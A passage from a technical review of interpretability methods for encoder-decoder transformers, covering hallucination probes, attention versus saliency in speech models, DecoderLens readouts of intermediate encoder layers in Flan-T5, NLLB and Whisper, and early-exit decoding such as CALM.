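| Source embeddings | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| Top encoder layer | 43.4% | 31.5% |
| Top decoder layer | 68.0% | 55.3% |
| Top decoder layer, cross-attention bypassed | 5.4% | 4.6% |

The gap is already present in the embeddings, and the encoder layers hardly widen it. Yan and colleagues conclude that weak embeddings are closely connected with hallucination. They also conclude that cross-attention is the most affected part of the decoder, because the gap nearly vanishes without it. Tests on five other kinds of text and on English-French showed similar gaps in the encoder.

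Neither conclusion follows firmly. The cases were chosen for their lack of overlap with a reference, and the probe's accuracy is measured against that same reference. A sentence with rare words or a free reference translation will tend to do badly on both, so the embeddings may only show that these sentences are hard to translate word by word. Without cross-attention, accuracy is about 5%, which is too low for a gap of 12 points. Layer 5 is more informative, because accuracy there is still 23.3% without cross-attention, but the gap shrinks from 11.3 points to 1.8. This suggests that the difference between the two groups reaches the decoder through the source. It can't show whether cross-attention attended to the wrong words or attended to the right ones and received poor vectors for them.

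A more basic problem with the decoder figures is that the model wasn't hallucinating when they were measured. The decoder was given the reference as its input (teacher forcing), and its top layer ranked the right token first 55.3% of the time even in the hallucinated cases. If a hallucination builds on the model's own wrong words, a probe under teacher forcing will miss it. Running the same probes word by word on the hallucinated output would examine hallucination more directly.

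Yan and colleagues also infer that cross-attention repairs some of the encoder's errors, but their scores can be explained without this. When they translated from the encoder alone, without attention weights, the gap in single-word BLEU between the full set and the hallucinated cases grew from 7.3 points at the embeddings to 17.5 at the top layer. With attention weights, the gap stayed almost level. But without the weights, both scores also rose with depth, and the gap didn't widen in relative terms, since the hallucinated cases reached 54% of the full set's score at the embeddings and 57% at the top layer.

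### Do attention weights show what the decoder used?

Attention weights are free, since the model computes them anyway, and people often read them as a map of what the model looked at. There are good reasons for doubt. A weight says how much of a vector the decoder takes, but not how large the vector is or what the rest of the layer does with it. Ferrando and colleagues compared raw weights with their contribution shares at the fifth decoder layer, averaged over five training runs. The alignment error was 47.7% for the weights and 38.8% for the contributions. (They note themselves that agreeing with human alignments doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model.)

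They also explain why attention maps often show heavy weight on the source's end marker and final full stop. A head's weights must sum to one, so the head can't attend to nothing. When it attends to a token that carries little information, the decoder's own state passes through nearly unchanged. On this account, a high weight on the end marker indicates that the decoder is relying on the words it has already written.

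Relevance propagation seems to contradict this, because Voita and colleagues found that the end marker influences the translation more than any other source token. The conflict may come from how they averaged over steps. They rescaled the source tokens' shares to sum to one at every step, so steps that barely use the source count as much as steps that depend on it. If the end marker dominates the steps that barely use the source, it can rank first without ever mattering much. They also suggest that the marker is useful in its own right, for example for judging the distance to the end of the sentence.

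Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested cross-attention directly in speech models by comparing attention weights with saliency maps, which show how much the output depends on each part of the input. To make a map, they hid random parts of the recording 20,000 times and measured how much the probabilities of each output token changed. The models had six or 12 decoder layers and up to 878 million parameters, and transcribed or translated English and Italian speech.

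In the smallest model, an English speech recogniser with six decoder layers, the correlation between attention and saliency at each layer was:

| Decoder layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.111 | 0.178 | 0.443 | 0.546 | 0.578 | 0.588 |

In the 12-layer model, the correlation stayed low through more of the layers. For English transcription, it was 0.320 at layer 4 and reached 0.581 at layer 7. These results come closest to replicating the division that Yang and colleagues described, but with larger models and a different kind of input. In both cases, attention in the lower part of the decoder is a poor indicator of which piece of the source a token depends on. Single heads were less reliable than whole layers, and none had a correlation above 0.521.

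Averaged over all layers, the correlations of the two larger models ranged from 0.49 to 0.63. Papi and colleagues describe this as attention accounting for 49–63% of the input's relevance, which is where the "half" in the title comes from. But a correlation isn't a percentage, and the usual way to convert it to a share of explained variation is to square it, which gives 24–40%.

Part of the mismatch arises because the encoder mixes the audio frames before they reach cross-attention. To remove this effect, Papi and colleagues made a second kind of map by blanking out encoder states instead of audio. The correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75, so cross-attention weights are an incomplete guide to which encoder states matter, even though cross-attention works on those states directly.

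Saliency maps have errors of their own, so a poor correlation between them and attention weights could be due to errors in either. Papi and colleagues therefore also deleted the audio that each method rated most important and measured how quickly the transcript deteriorated, with 100 as the best possible score. Attention scored 41.2 and the full saliency map 91.3. The full map distinguishes sound frequencies as well as moments in time, which attention weights can't do. When reduced to moments in time alone, the same map scored 52.9. Most of the gap between 41.2 and 91.3 is therefore due to the missing frequencies, and the fairer comparison is 41.2 against 52.9. Saliency maps also take far longer to produce, about 27 hours for the smallest model on the test set, compared with about two and a half minutes to transcribe the set and store the attention weights.

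Cross-attention can be useful even when it only partly explains a model's output. *NPUsper* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect hallucinations while Whisper transcribes live speech on a phone or laptop. Whisper was trained on 30-second segments and often invents words when it gets a shorter one. Other systems avoid this by padding the audio, which wastes computation. *NPUsper* instead compares the cross-attention weights for each new word with those for the previous word, using the last decoder layer because its alignment in time is sharpest. It finds the points in the audio where attention increased most and where it decreased most. If the increase is earlier in the recording than the decrease, attention has jumped backwards, and the system stops writing.

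This rule alone reduced hallucinations from 34.4% to 4.4% on 250 recordings without padding, but about three quarters of the alarms were false. Punctuation caused some of these, since a comma has no sound and its attention spreads over the whole recording. Lee and colleagues then smoothed the weights and ignored punctuation and word fragments, which eliminated the hallucinations with about 10% false alarms. With the same settings, the hallucination rate fell from 24.0% to 2.0% in a larger version of Whisper and from 36.4% to 6.8% in an even larger one.

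The rule depends only on whether attention moves forwards or backwards, which the weights can show even if they don't give the correct importance of every frame. It also relies on the speech and transcript being in the same order. A decoder translating "I have seen the dog" as "Ich habe den Hund gesehen" has to move its attention back from "dog" to "seen" for the last word, so the same rule would reject a correct translation.

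## What has the encoder worked out before its last layer?

A chart of decoder layers doesn't show how the encoder produced its output. Xu and colleagues trained projections that read the encoder's layers, but these recover words one at a time. DecoderLens needs no training. It passes the states of an intermediate encoder layer to the decoder, which writes a complete text from them.

### From an encoder layer to a complete output

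To read encoder layer $i$, Langedijk and colleagues do the following:

1. Run the encoder on the whole input and stop after layer $i$.
2. Apply the encoder's final normalisation to the state at every position.
3. Give these vectors to the cross-attention sub-layer of every decoder layer, in place of the final encoder output.
4. Let the decoder generate an output from the start marker onwards, with its usual search and its own tokens as the decoding history.

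With $w$ for the input and $f$ for the normalisation, this is

$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(w,i)=\mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i)\big)$$

When $i$ is the top layer, the formula describes the normal model, so the code has to reproduce the normal output there.

While the logit lens applies the unembedding to a single state, DecoderLens runs the full decoder on the states at all source positions, once for each output token. The result is easy to read, but much of it comes from the decoder, which may complete what the encoder left unfinished or make up a sentence. Errors also accumulate, because each wrong word becomes part of the context for every later word.

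The normalisation in step 2 matters more here than in the logit lens, where dividing a state by a positive number can't reorder the tokens. In cross-attention, the encoder states supply the keys, and longer keys produce scores further from zero. Suppose a decoder query has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three source words, which the softmax turns into weights of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the states were five times as long, the scores would be 10, 5 and 0, and the first word would get 99.3% of the weight. If they were a fifth as long, the weights would be 40%, 33% and 27%. The value vectors would grow or shrink too, so the source would contribute too much or too little compared with the decoder's own state. Glazer and colleagues, who call this procedure the Encoder Lens, found that Whisper's decoder struggles to produce coherent or grammatical text without this step. As with the logit lens, the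 step is unnecessary in the 2017 design.

### Capital cities

Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of Flan-T5 for the capitals of the 193 United Nations member states, using prompts of the form "What is the capital of X?" both with normal capitalization and in lower case. For each encoder layer, they sorted the outputs into seven types, including correct answers, other cities, the country's name and repetitions of the question.

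With capital letters, all three models gave more correct answers from a middle encoder layer than from the top one. In lower case, the top layer was always best. The three-billion-parameter model gave these outputs for Colombia:

| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | What |
| 3 and 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
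| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 21 | colombia |
| 24 | bogota |

The smallest model repeated the question through many layers. The largest did this less and, for capitalised prompts, reached correct answers much earlier.

Langedijk and colleagues conclude that Flan-T5 encodes geographical information better in its middle layers than at the top. They suspect that the lower-case prompts behave differently because the tokenizer splits 188 of the 193 country names into several pieces in lower case, but only 87 when capitalised. The encoder would first have to put the pieces together, which could explain why lower-case names need more layers, but not why accuracy falls towards the top for capitalised ones. The paper does not report separate results for split and unsplit capitalised names, which would test the explanation directly. If splitting is the cause, the 87 split names should behave like the lower-case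 prompts and the other 106 should not.

The conclusion about geography also attributes to the encoder something the decoder may have done. The states at layer 12 might contain only the information that the question is about a capital and that the country is Colombia. The decoder has 24 layers and could supply "Bogotá" from its own weights. One could check this by encoding "What is the capital of" and "Colombia" separately and giving the decoder both sets of states together. If it still answered "Bogotá", the encoder would not have needed to connect the country with its capital.

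The paper incorrectly states that all three Flan-T5 models have 1,024 numbers per hidden state. This is true of the original T5 at these sizes, but Flan-T5 follows version 1.1, so its three models have 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. The paper also incorrectly states that its experiments cover only models with fewer than 700 million parameters. The smallest of the three Flan-T5 models has 780 million, and Whisper-medium, which the paper also tests, has 769 million according to *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice* (2026).

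### Logic puzzles

Langedijk and colleagues also trained small models on a task with clear rules, because it is hard to know what steps Flan-T5 should go through to find a capital. Each model had six encoder and six decoder layers and learned from 800,000 random formulas of propositional logic. Given a formula with up to five variables, the model outputs a list of values that makes it true, leaving out variables that don't matter. The models solved 93% of new formulas.

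With five variables, each 0, 1 or absent, there are $3^5-1=242$ possible outputs in the correct format. On average, 29% of them make a given formula true, so a random answer in the correct format would be right 29% of the time. DecoderLens scores below 29% at the embedding layer and at encoder layers 1 and 2. At layers 3 and 4 it scores well above 29%, and its outputs contain fewer variables that don't appear in the formula.

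The formula $\neg d \oplus \neg a$ means that exactly one of "not d" and "not a" is true, so a and d must have different values. Of the 242 outputs, 54 satisfy this (two choices for the pair, times 27 for the other three variables), or 22%. The encoder layers give:

| Encoder layer | Output | not d | not a | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a 1, b 1, c 1, e 1 | unknown | false | undecided |
| 1 | a 1, b 1, d 1, e 1 | false | false | false |
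| 2 | a 0, d 0, e 0 | true | true | false |
| 3 | a 0, b 0, d 0 | true | true | false |
| 4 to 6 | a 0, d 1 | false | true | true |

At layer 3, both variables have the value that makes their own part of the formula true. Langedijk and colleagues call this a local solution, because each variable gets its value without regard to the others. It works for conjunctions such as $a \wedge \neg b$, which layer 3 can already solve. It always fails for a simple exclusive or, which is false when both sides are true. At layer 3, the output contained a local solution for at least one of the two subformulas in 87% of cases and for both in 53%, or 70% of subformulas on average. Choosing values at random for four separate variables would give 44% and 6%. Other layers produced local solutions far less often.

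This is good evidence that the layer-3 states contain something specific about each variable. The step from layer 3 to layer 4 is harder to interpret because some of the tests group exclusive or with its opposite, "if and only if". A local solution always satisfies "if and only if" when the formula is simple, so a layer could appear to handle part of this group without comparing any variables.

The decoder may also do some of the comparing. It outputs "a 0" before it outputs a value for d, so the states at layer 4 might specify only that a and d differ. Forcing the output to begin with "a 1" would test this. If the decoder then wrote "d 0", the encoder would have passed on the relation between the variables. If the decoder still wrote "d 1", the encoder would have passed on one fixed answer.

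The last two layers also shorten some answers that are already correct. About 20% of their outputs are the previous layer's output with an average of 1.3 variables removed. For $\neg b \wedge (c \vee a)$, for example, layers 2 to 4 give "a 1, b 0, c 1", and layer 5 drops the unnecessary "c 1". In 2.6% of cases, layer 5 gives a correct answer and layer 6 a wrong one, but only a fifth of these errors come from removing a needed variable.

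### Translation and the output language

For translation, Langedijk and colleagues used the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 and 1,012 sentences. They translated between English and three languages with plenty of training data (Italian, French and Dutch), and between English and two with little (Xhosa and Zulu). Translation quality rises rapidly about halfway through the encoder's 12 layers in every direction except from English into Xhosa and Zulu.

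NLLB's encoder receives only the source text and a tag for the source language, while the decoder receives the tag for the output language. An English sentence therefore has the same state at encoder layer 6 whether the output will be French or Zulu. Langedijk and colleagues list translation for low-resource languages among the harder tasks that only the final encoder layers handle, but the encoder can't be processing the sentence more slowly for Zulu. Either a Zulu translation needs information that only the upper layers add, or the decoder handles unfamiliar states less well when it generates Zulu. Langedijk and colleagues suggest the second explanation when they discuss the translation results.

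Outputs from the first half of the encoder contain many repetitions. In one French-to-English example about a funeral in Rome, the source text mentions 4,000,000 people. The output from layer 2 has 4,000 people in an unnamed city, and those from layers 4 and 5 add Rome but translate "enterrement" (funeral) as "entertainment". The output from layer 6 has the right number and mentions the funeral. "Entertainment" seems to come from the spelling of the French word, so the layers below 6 apparently pass on pieces of the word before the decoder can recover its meaning in the sentence.

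Langedijk and colleagues also compared the grammatical structure of source and translation. For the three high-resource languages, the outputs stay closer to the source's structure than human translations do, and this changes little across the layers they measured. They take this as further evidence that the middle layers work locally. But they measured only layers whose outputs score above 10 BLEU, and if the top layer also stays close to the source, this closeness doesn't distinguish the middle layers.

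*It's Not a Walk in the Park!* (2025) uses DecoderLens to find where translation systems capture or lose the meaning of idioms. On COMET, a learned score of translation quality, NLLB scores 0.88 for German news translated into English and 0.67 for idioms. The study applied DecoderLens to every encoder layer of NLLB, Whisper and SeamlessM4T (a Meta model for speech and text), and two annotators classified the translations of 50 examples. Here, too, a literal translation at a middle layer could mean either that the encoder has not yet recognised the idiom or that the decoder translates word by word when its input is unfamiliar.

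### Whisper's encoder

Whisper's encoder has to turn sound into a form the decoder can use to write words. Langedijk and colleagues tested three sizes of Whisper on 100 recordings in each of nine languages. In their example for Whisper-medium, which has 24 encoder layers, the spoken sentence is "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy". Layers 1 to 7 give no output. Layer 9 gives "tornado", layer 13 repeats irrelevant words, and layer 14 gives "tony i am glad you are here". Layer 15 gives the whole sentence with one mistake, "news" instead of "in use", which later layers gradually correct by layer 21. Most recordings followed a similar pattern.

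A moderate improvement in the encoder's states can look like a sudden breakthrough in the text, so it would be wrong to infer that layer 15 recognises a whole sentence at once. The sentence has 14 words, and the decoder needs the earlier ones to be right to continue correctly. If each word has an 80% chance of being right when all the words before it are right, the whole sentence comes out right in $0.8^{14}$, or 4%, of cases. At 95% per word, this rises to 49%.

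Error rates also fall at lower layers for transcription than for translation into English. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that the encoder encodes the information needed for transcription earlier than the information needed for translation. As with French and Zulu, the encoder's states are identical for both tasks, because only the decoder receives the token that sets the task. The result shows that translation requires more from the states, or that the decoder is worse at using intermediate states when it translates.

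Glazer and colleagues applied the procedure to Whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder layers, using 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Up to about layer 22, the output was mostly empty or just punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes produced a grammatical sentence that began like the recording and then departed from it. For a recording that starts "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27, many outputs repeated themselves in a loop. This happened in about 60% of the samples and was worst at layer 30. Only layers 31 and 32 gave correct transcripts.

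Some of these outputs include parts of the recording, so "fluent but unrelated" doesn't fully describe them. One speaker says "They worry me terribly", then "I'd like to see what this lovely furniture looks like". Layer 26 gives "I'd like to see what this looks like", which has most of the second clause in the right order. Layer 30 gives "They worry me" over and over. In a Chinese recording, the speaker uses an expression meaning "first- and second-tier", which contains the characters for "one" and "two". The layer 30 output starts with the correct three characters, reaches "one, two" and continues counting to eight. In both cases, the decoder seems to pick up part of what was said and then continue from its own text.

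Usable text begins at layer 15 of 24 in Whisper-medium, 63% of the way up, in one study, but only at layer 31 of 32 in Whisper-large-v3 in the other. Model size probably isn't the whole reason. In *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) used the procedure on Whisper-large-v2, which also has 32 encoder layers. In Cebuano, a Philippine language, layer 29 gave a character error rate of 17.6%, slightly better than the final layer's 19.2%. Large-v3's training may have made its middle layers harder for the decoder to turn into text. The recordings also differ. Some of those used by Glazer and colleagues come from audiobooks, whose long sentences offer more chances for a loop to start. Running all three models on the same recordings with the same search settings would settle much of the question.

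### Has the encoder not computed it, or can the decoder not read it?

The decoder learned to read only final encoder states, so it may produce an empty or wrong output from layer 20 even if that layer contains the right information in a different arrangement. The logit lens fails in the same way on a state whose numbers are in an unfamiliar order. A bad output therefore doesn't show that the encoder still has work to do. Lioubashevski and colleagues expected such differences to be so large that they applied the logit lens only to Whisper's decoder.

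The kind of failure also depends on the decoder. When the states are unreadable, Whisper tends to output nothing, while Flan-T5 repeats the question. The logic model outputs a well-formed answer, and Langedijk and colleagues found that it lists variables and values in the correct order even when its input is random noise. A correctly formatted output is therefore not evidence that the encoder has done anything.

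According to Glazer and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio uses the frozen encoder of Whisper-large-v3 with a different decoder, which allows a rare comparison. Qwen2-Audio gives accurate transcripts from the last five encoder layers, while Whisper's own decoder does so only from the last two. If the encoder is unchanged, layers 28 to 30 contain enough information for a transcript, and Whisper's decoder fails at those layers because it can't read them. If Qwen2-Audio's developers trained the encoder further, the states differ and the comparison doesn't hold. "Accurate" also slightly overstates the quality of the transcripts. In a Spanish example, layer 29 gives only the first part of the passage, with several mistakes, and layer 28 switches to English after two words.

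Below these layers, Qwen2-Audio outputs memorised sentences. "Kids are talking by the door" appeared for 390 of the 400 recordings. The phrase probably comes from a collection of acted emotional speech in the training data. An analyst who saw it for only one recording might take it for a faulty transcription, so it helps to know what a decoder outputs when it gets no usable input from the encoder.

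*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It studies the encoders of two English speech recognisers from NVIDIA that have no cross-attention. In the simpler one, an output layer turns each final encoder state directly into text symbols. When Sayed and colleagues attached this output layer to earlier encoder layers, it produced no usable text before the last of the 18 layers. Word error rates were at least 108% (extra words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%). Yet a linear probe identified the right symbol for 81% of the audio frames two layers below the top and for 92% one layer below.

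The symbols were apparently there, in a form that the model's output layer couldn't use. The 81% may overstate this somewhat, because recognisers of this type assign a blank to frames where no new symbol begins, and a probe can score well on blanks without recognising any speech. The probe was also scored against the output of the model's own final layer.

Sayed and colleagues address the objection that the output layer was never trained on such states. They bypassed one encoder layer at a time and let the layers above it run. Bypassing any single middle layer had little effect, while bypassing the last one ruined nearly every transcript. They argue that the output layer always received states in the format it was trained on, missing only one layer's computation. This is true for the middle layers, but no layer follows the last one to restore the format. Bypassing the last layer gives the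 output layer the state from one layer below, as the earlier readout did. The large effect there could therefore be due to missing information, an unfamiliar format, or both.

### A trained alignment and other controls

Langedijk and colleagues say the lower layers probably give empty and invented outputs because they represent features differently. They suggest adjusting the states to match the final layer, as the tuned lens does for language models, but left this out to test the method without any training. They also recommend combining DecoderLens with other methods, because it doesn't show which part of a layer solves a task, or how.

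Such an alignment would have one affine map for each encoder layer, with the encoder and decoder frozen. The map would replace each state $h_j^i$ with $A_i h_j^i + b_i$ before the normalisation. Training would then minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D\big(p_t\,\|\,q_t^i\big)\Big]$$

where $p_t$ is the decoder's distribution for token $t$ with the final encoder output, and $q_t^i$ its distribution with the adjusted states of layer $i$. Both would use the same decoding history.

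The map treats each position separately, so it can't combine information from different words or moments in the recording, as the missing self-attention layers would. If Whisper-large-v3 wrote correct transcripts from layer 22 with such a map, the information would already be present at that layer, and the upper layers would mainly convert it into the decoder's format. If the map didn't help, the upper layers would probably be doing more than converting the format, although a simple map could also miss information that needs a more complex conversion.

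A trained map can itself learn part of the task, as Xu and colleagues' projection did. Researchers should therefore also try the same map on an encoder with random weights, and run the test on new recordings.

Teacher forcing is another control, and it requires no training. At layer 30, the decoder loops on "They worry me". One could give it the correct beginning of the transcript at every step and check how highly it ranks "terribly" and every later word. High ranks would mean that the states contain the words and that the loop comes from the decoder's own earlier output. One could also give the decoder noise or the states of an unrelated recording. Any output that appears just as often under these conditions comes from the decoder.

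The replacement procedure can also cause errors. In the second of the two recognisers, Sayed and colleagues replaced the final encoder output with a separately computed copy of itself. The word error rate should not have changed, but it rose from 7.28% to 9.69% on 80 clean recordings and from 15.18% to 26.89% on reverberant ones. They therefore compared layers only with each other, not with the normal model.

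### When an earlier layer gives the better output

The decoder's training favours the encoder's final layer, so a middle layer may do worse than the top one because of a mismatch with the decoder. That mismatch can't easily explain why a lower layer would do better, as happens with Flan-T5's capitals. Such results suggest that the upper layers sometimes add something harmful.

Shim and colleagues looked for this effect in seven languages with little training data. For each language, they used one set of recordings to choose the best encoder layer of Whisper-large-v2 between 24 and 32, and then measured character error rates on another:

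| Language | Chosen layer | Error at chosen layer | Error at layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz | 24 | 100.5% | 138.2% |
| Irish | 31 | 79.2% | 85.5% |
| Javanese | 29 | 36.1% | 41.3% |
| Cebuano | 29 | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| Kabuverdianu | 29 | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| Sorani Kurdish | 32 | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Asturian | 32 | 16.4% | 16.4% |

Choosing the layer on separate recordings makes this a fairer test than picking the best of 24 layers on the same questions. The largest gain, on Kyrgyz, is the least meaningful. Layer 24's error rate there is slightly above 100%, the rate for an empty transcript, so it may beat layer 32 only because it leads the decoder to write less. Javanese is more informative than the other cases, because the decoder writes many Indonesian words when given the final layer but uses spellings closer to the speaker's Javanese when given layer 29. Shim and colleagues also found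 that Whisper's final encoder layers represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages. They propose that stopping earlier weakens the model's bias towards languages it transcribes well.

*When Less Is More?* (De Cristofaro, Vietti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in wav2vec2, a speech model that has an encoder but no decoder. The researchers applied its final output layer to lower encoder layers for 48 short recordings of Sardinian. The error rate for individual speech sounds was 36.73% at the top layer, 35.40% two layers below, and 50.03% four layers below. They also counted 53 sounds that a slightly lower layer identified correctly but the top layer got wrong.

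An improvement of 1.33 percentage points on 48 recordings from four speakers is small, and De Cristofaro and colleagues chose the best layer on those same recordings. The reference transcripts may also penalise the top layer unfairly. In one recording, the top two layers marked a vowel as long where the reference has a short one. The researchers measured the vowel at about 297 milliseconds, which is long, so the marking scored as an error was accurate.

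## Can the decoder stop once its prediction looks settled?

If no later layer will change a decoder layer's top-ranked token, the decoder could output that token immediately and skip the remaining layers. This is called early exit, and engineers use it to save time. It also tests the readouts, because if the intermediate predictions were final, stopping early should leave the finished text almost the same.

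Part of that test is uninformative, though, because running all the layers and then writing the token that was on top at each saturation layer gives the model's normal output by definition. Early exit is only informative if the decoder has to work without something that a full run provides. This may be the later layers' predictions, since a decoder at layer 3 has no access to layer 4's prediction and needs some other sign that the token has settled. Or it may be the states that the skipped layers would have computed, which later tokens might need.

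### Six exits in one translation model

Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, attached an output classifier to each of six decoder blocks (their word for layers). Classifier $n$ computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_n h_t^n)$. This looks like a logit lens, but each block can have its own matrix, and all six classifiers are in place while the network learns. The training loss averages over them:

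$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{n=1}^{6}\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid h_{t-1}^n)$$

Every block therefore has to predict the reference token itself, as well as prepare a state for the block above. The researchers trained this model on 160,000 German-English sentence pairs and made it stop at the same block for every token. For comparison, they trained six standard models with one to six decoder blocks. The BLEU scores on the test set were:

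| Decoder blocks used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate standard model for each depth | 33.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.8 |
| One model, stopped at that block | 33.2 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 | 35.0 | 34.9 |

Stopping at block 3 gives 34.8, the same as the standard six-block model. But a standard model with only two blocks reaches 34.6. The task needs few decoder layers, as Xu and colleagues also found when they moved layers from the decoder to the encoder, so the match at block 3 is weak evidence of where predictions settle in a standard six-block decoder.

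To choose a depth for each token, Elbayad and colleagues needed examples of good exits. They computed these from the reference translation using two rules, called oracles. The likelihood oracle picks the block $n$ with the highest $\log p_n(y)-\lambda n$, where $p_n(y)$ is the probability that block $n$ gives the reference token $y$ and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each additional block. The correctness oracle replaces the log probability with 1 if the block ranks the reference token first and 0 if it doesn't.

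Suppose the six blocks give "Hund" probabilities of 20%, 60%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 96%, "Hund" ranks first from block 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The likelihood oracle picks block 3, whose value of −0.41 is slightly higher than block 4's −0.45. The correctness oracle picks block 2. If no block ranked "Hund" first, the correctness oracle would pick block 1, because running more blocks would increase the penalty without making the prediction correct. An oracle exit at block 1 can therefore mean either that the token is easy or that no block gets it right. Neither oracle locates the saturation layer, since both use the reference instead of the model's final choice.

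A small classifier then learned to imitate the oracle, deciding after each block whether to stop. With the correctness oracle, the model scored 34.73 BLEU using an average of 1.42 blocks per token. On a much larger English-French task with 35.5 million sentence pairs, the best version matched the standard model's 43.4 BLEU using 2.40 blocks.

The model tended to run more blocks before stopping at the start of a sentence and fewer near the end, especially for the final full stop and the end marker. In one English-French example, it ran more blocks for the article "les" because the English source had "passengers" without an article. This single example fits the suspicion that, in translation, predictions for function words can settle late.

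### How confident is confident enough?

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM), Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) used a version of T5 with eight decoder layers. They too trained it with a loss at every layer, but weighted the loss at layer $i$ by $i/36$, so the top layer's loss counted eight times as much as the bottom layer's.

The comparison covered three confidence measures. The softmax margin is the difference in probability between the top two tokens. State similarity is the cosine similarity between a layer's state and the state from the layer below. The third measure comes from a linear classifier trained on the frozen model to predict whether a layer's top token matches the final layer's.

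The four-layer toy decoder from the logit-lens example shows how the first two can go wrong:

| Layer | Top token | Softmax margin | Similarity to the state below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Der | 0.37 | |
| 2 | Mann | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Hund | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Hund | 0.72 | 0.96 |

With a margin threshold of 0.40, the decoder stops at layer 2 and outputs "Mann", but with 0.45 it stops at layer 3 and outputs "Hund". State similarity doesn't distinguish these two layers, and a threshold of 0.90 is met only at layer 4, when no layers are left to skip.

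The threshold has to be set somehow, and a user cares about the whole text more than about single tokens. Schuster and colleagues therefore start from a tolerance $\delta$ for the whole output. With $D$ as a measure of difference between two texts, from 0 to 1, they require

$$P\big(\mathbb{E}[D(Y_{\text{early}},Y_{\text{full}})]\le\delta\big)\ge 0.95$$

To find a suitable threshold, they run the model with and without early exit on $n$ calibration inputs. They begin with a strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they take the average difference $\hat{E}$ and compute $e^{-2n(\delta-\hat{E})^2}$, which limits how likely such a good result would be if the true difference exceeded $\delta$. With 1,000 inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, an average difference of 0.05 gives 0.007, which passes the 0.05 limit. If the next threshold has an average difference of 0.07, the result is 0.17,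 so the search stops and keeps the previous threshold. (In practice, they used a somewhat tighter bound.)

This procedure needs no reference translations. A second version uses them and limits the loss of quality instead. In both versions, the guarantee applies to the average over inputs like those in the calibration set, so a single translation can still differ by much more than $\delta$. *Fast yet Safe* (2024) repeated the summarisation and question-answering experiments with 100 or 1,000 calibration examples instead of about 8,000. It used a different statistical bound, which allowed earlier exits with the same kind of guarantee.

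The average number of decoder layers per token, out of eight, was:

| Measure | Tolerance | News summaries | English-French translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax margin | 0.10 | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| State similarity | 0.10 | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |
| Trained classifier | 0.10 | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |
| Softmax margin | 0.25 | 2.62 | 1.76 | 1.03 |
| State similarity | 0.25 | 7.97 | 2.84 | 2.00 |
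| Trained classifier | 0.25 | 4.51 | 2.97 | 1.37 |

Schuster and colleagues also tried an oracle that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's. It used an average of 1.5 layers for summarization, 1.3 for translation and 1.2 for question answering, with practically no loss of quality. In translation, stopping based on the softmax margin took 3.35 layers to stay within the stricter tolerance. Most of the additional layers widened the margin of a token that the decoder already ranked first.

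Using fewer layers doesn't always reduce computation. The softmax margin requires a score for every vocabulary token after every layer. In translation at the stricter tolerance, this increased the decoder's total operations by about half, although the estimated speed doubled because the scoring can run alongside the next layer. Some of the speed estimates are also hard to explain. With the trained classifier, translation used an average of 5.50 of the 8 layers and was estimated to be 2.05 times as fast, but skipping 2.50 layers could make it at most 1.45 times as fast. The estimates came from 200 examples, which may not have been typical.

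### The states that nobody computed

If "Der" exits at layer 3 of a six-layer decoder and the next token needs all six layers, self-attention in layers 4 to 6 will be missing the keys and values for "Der". The decoder can still compute those for layer 4 from the state after layer 3. But those for layers 5 and 6 depend on the states after layers 4 and 5, which the decoder never produced for that position. Cross-attention doesn't have this problem, because its keys and values come from the encoder.

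Elbayad and colleagues copied the last available state to the layers above. If that is the state after layer 3, layers 5 and 6 use it in place of the output of the layer just below them, and each applies its own key and value matrices to it. By the paper's formulas for computation, this takes about a seventh of the matrix calculations needed to run the whole layer.

Elbayad and colleagues expected the model to need training on copied states, so they trained some versions with randomly chosen exits. Versions trained without random exits did slightly better, even when every token exited at a random block (35.5 BLEU on the validation set, against 35.3 for the most comparable version trained with random exits). The researchers suspect this is because residual connections already carry features from lower blocks to higher ones.

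In CALM's oracle experiment, every exit agrees with the final layer's choice, so the experiment isolates the effect of copying states. On news summaries, the ROUGE-L score (overlap with the reference, out of 100) was 38.24 with copied states and 38.32 with the full model. Even when later tokens had access only to the layer-1 states of earlier ones, the score was 38.31. In this model, later tokens apparently need very little of what the upper layers would have added at earlier positions. But the score fell to 23.02 when the finished keys and values were copied, instead of the state that each layer uses to compute its own.

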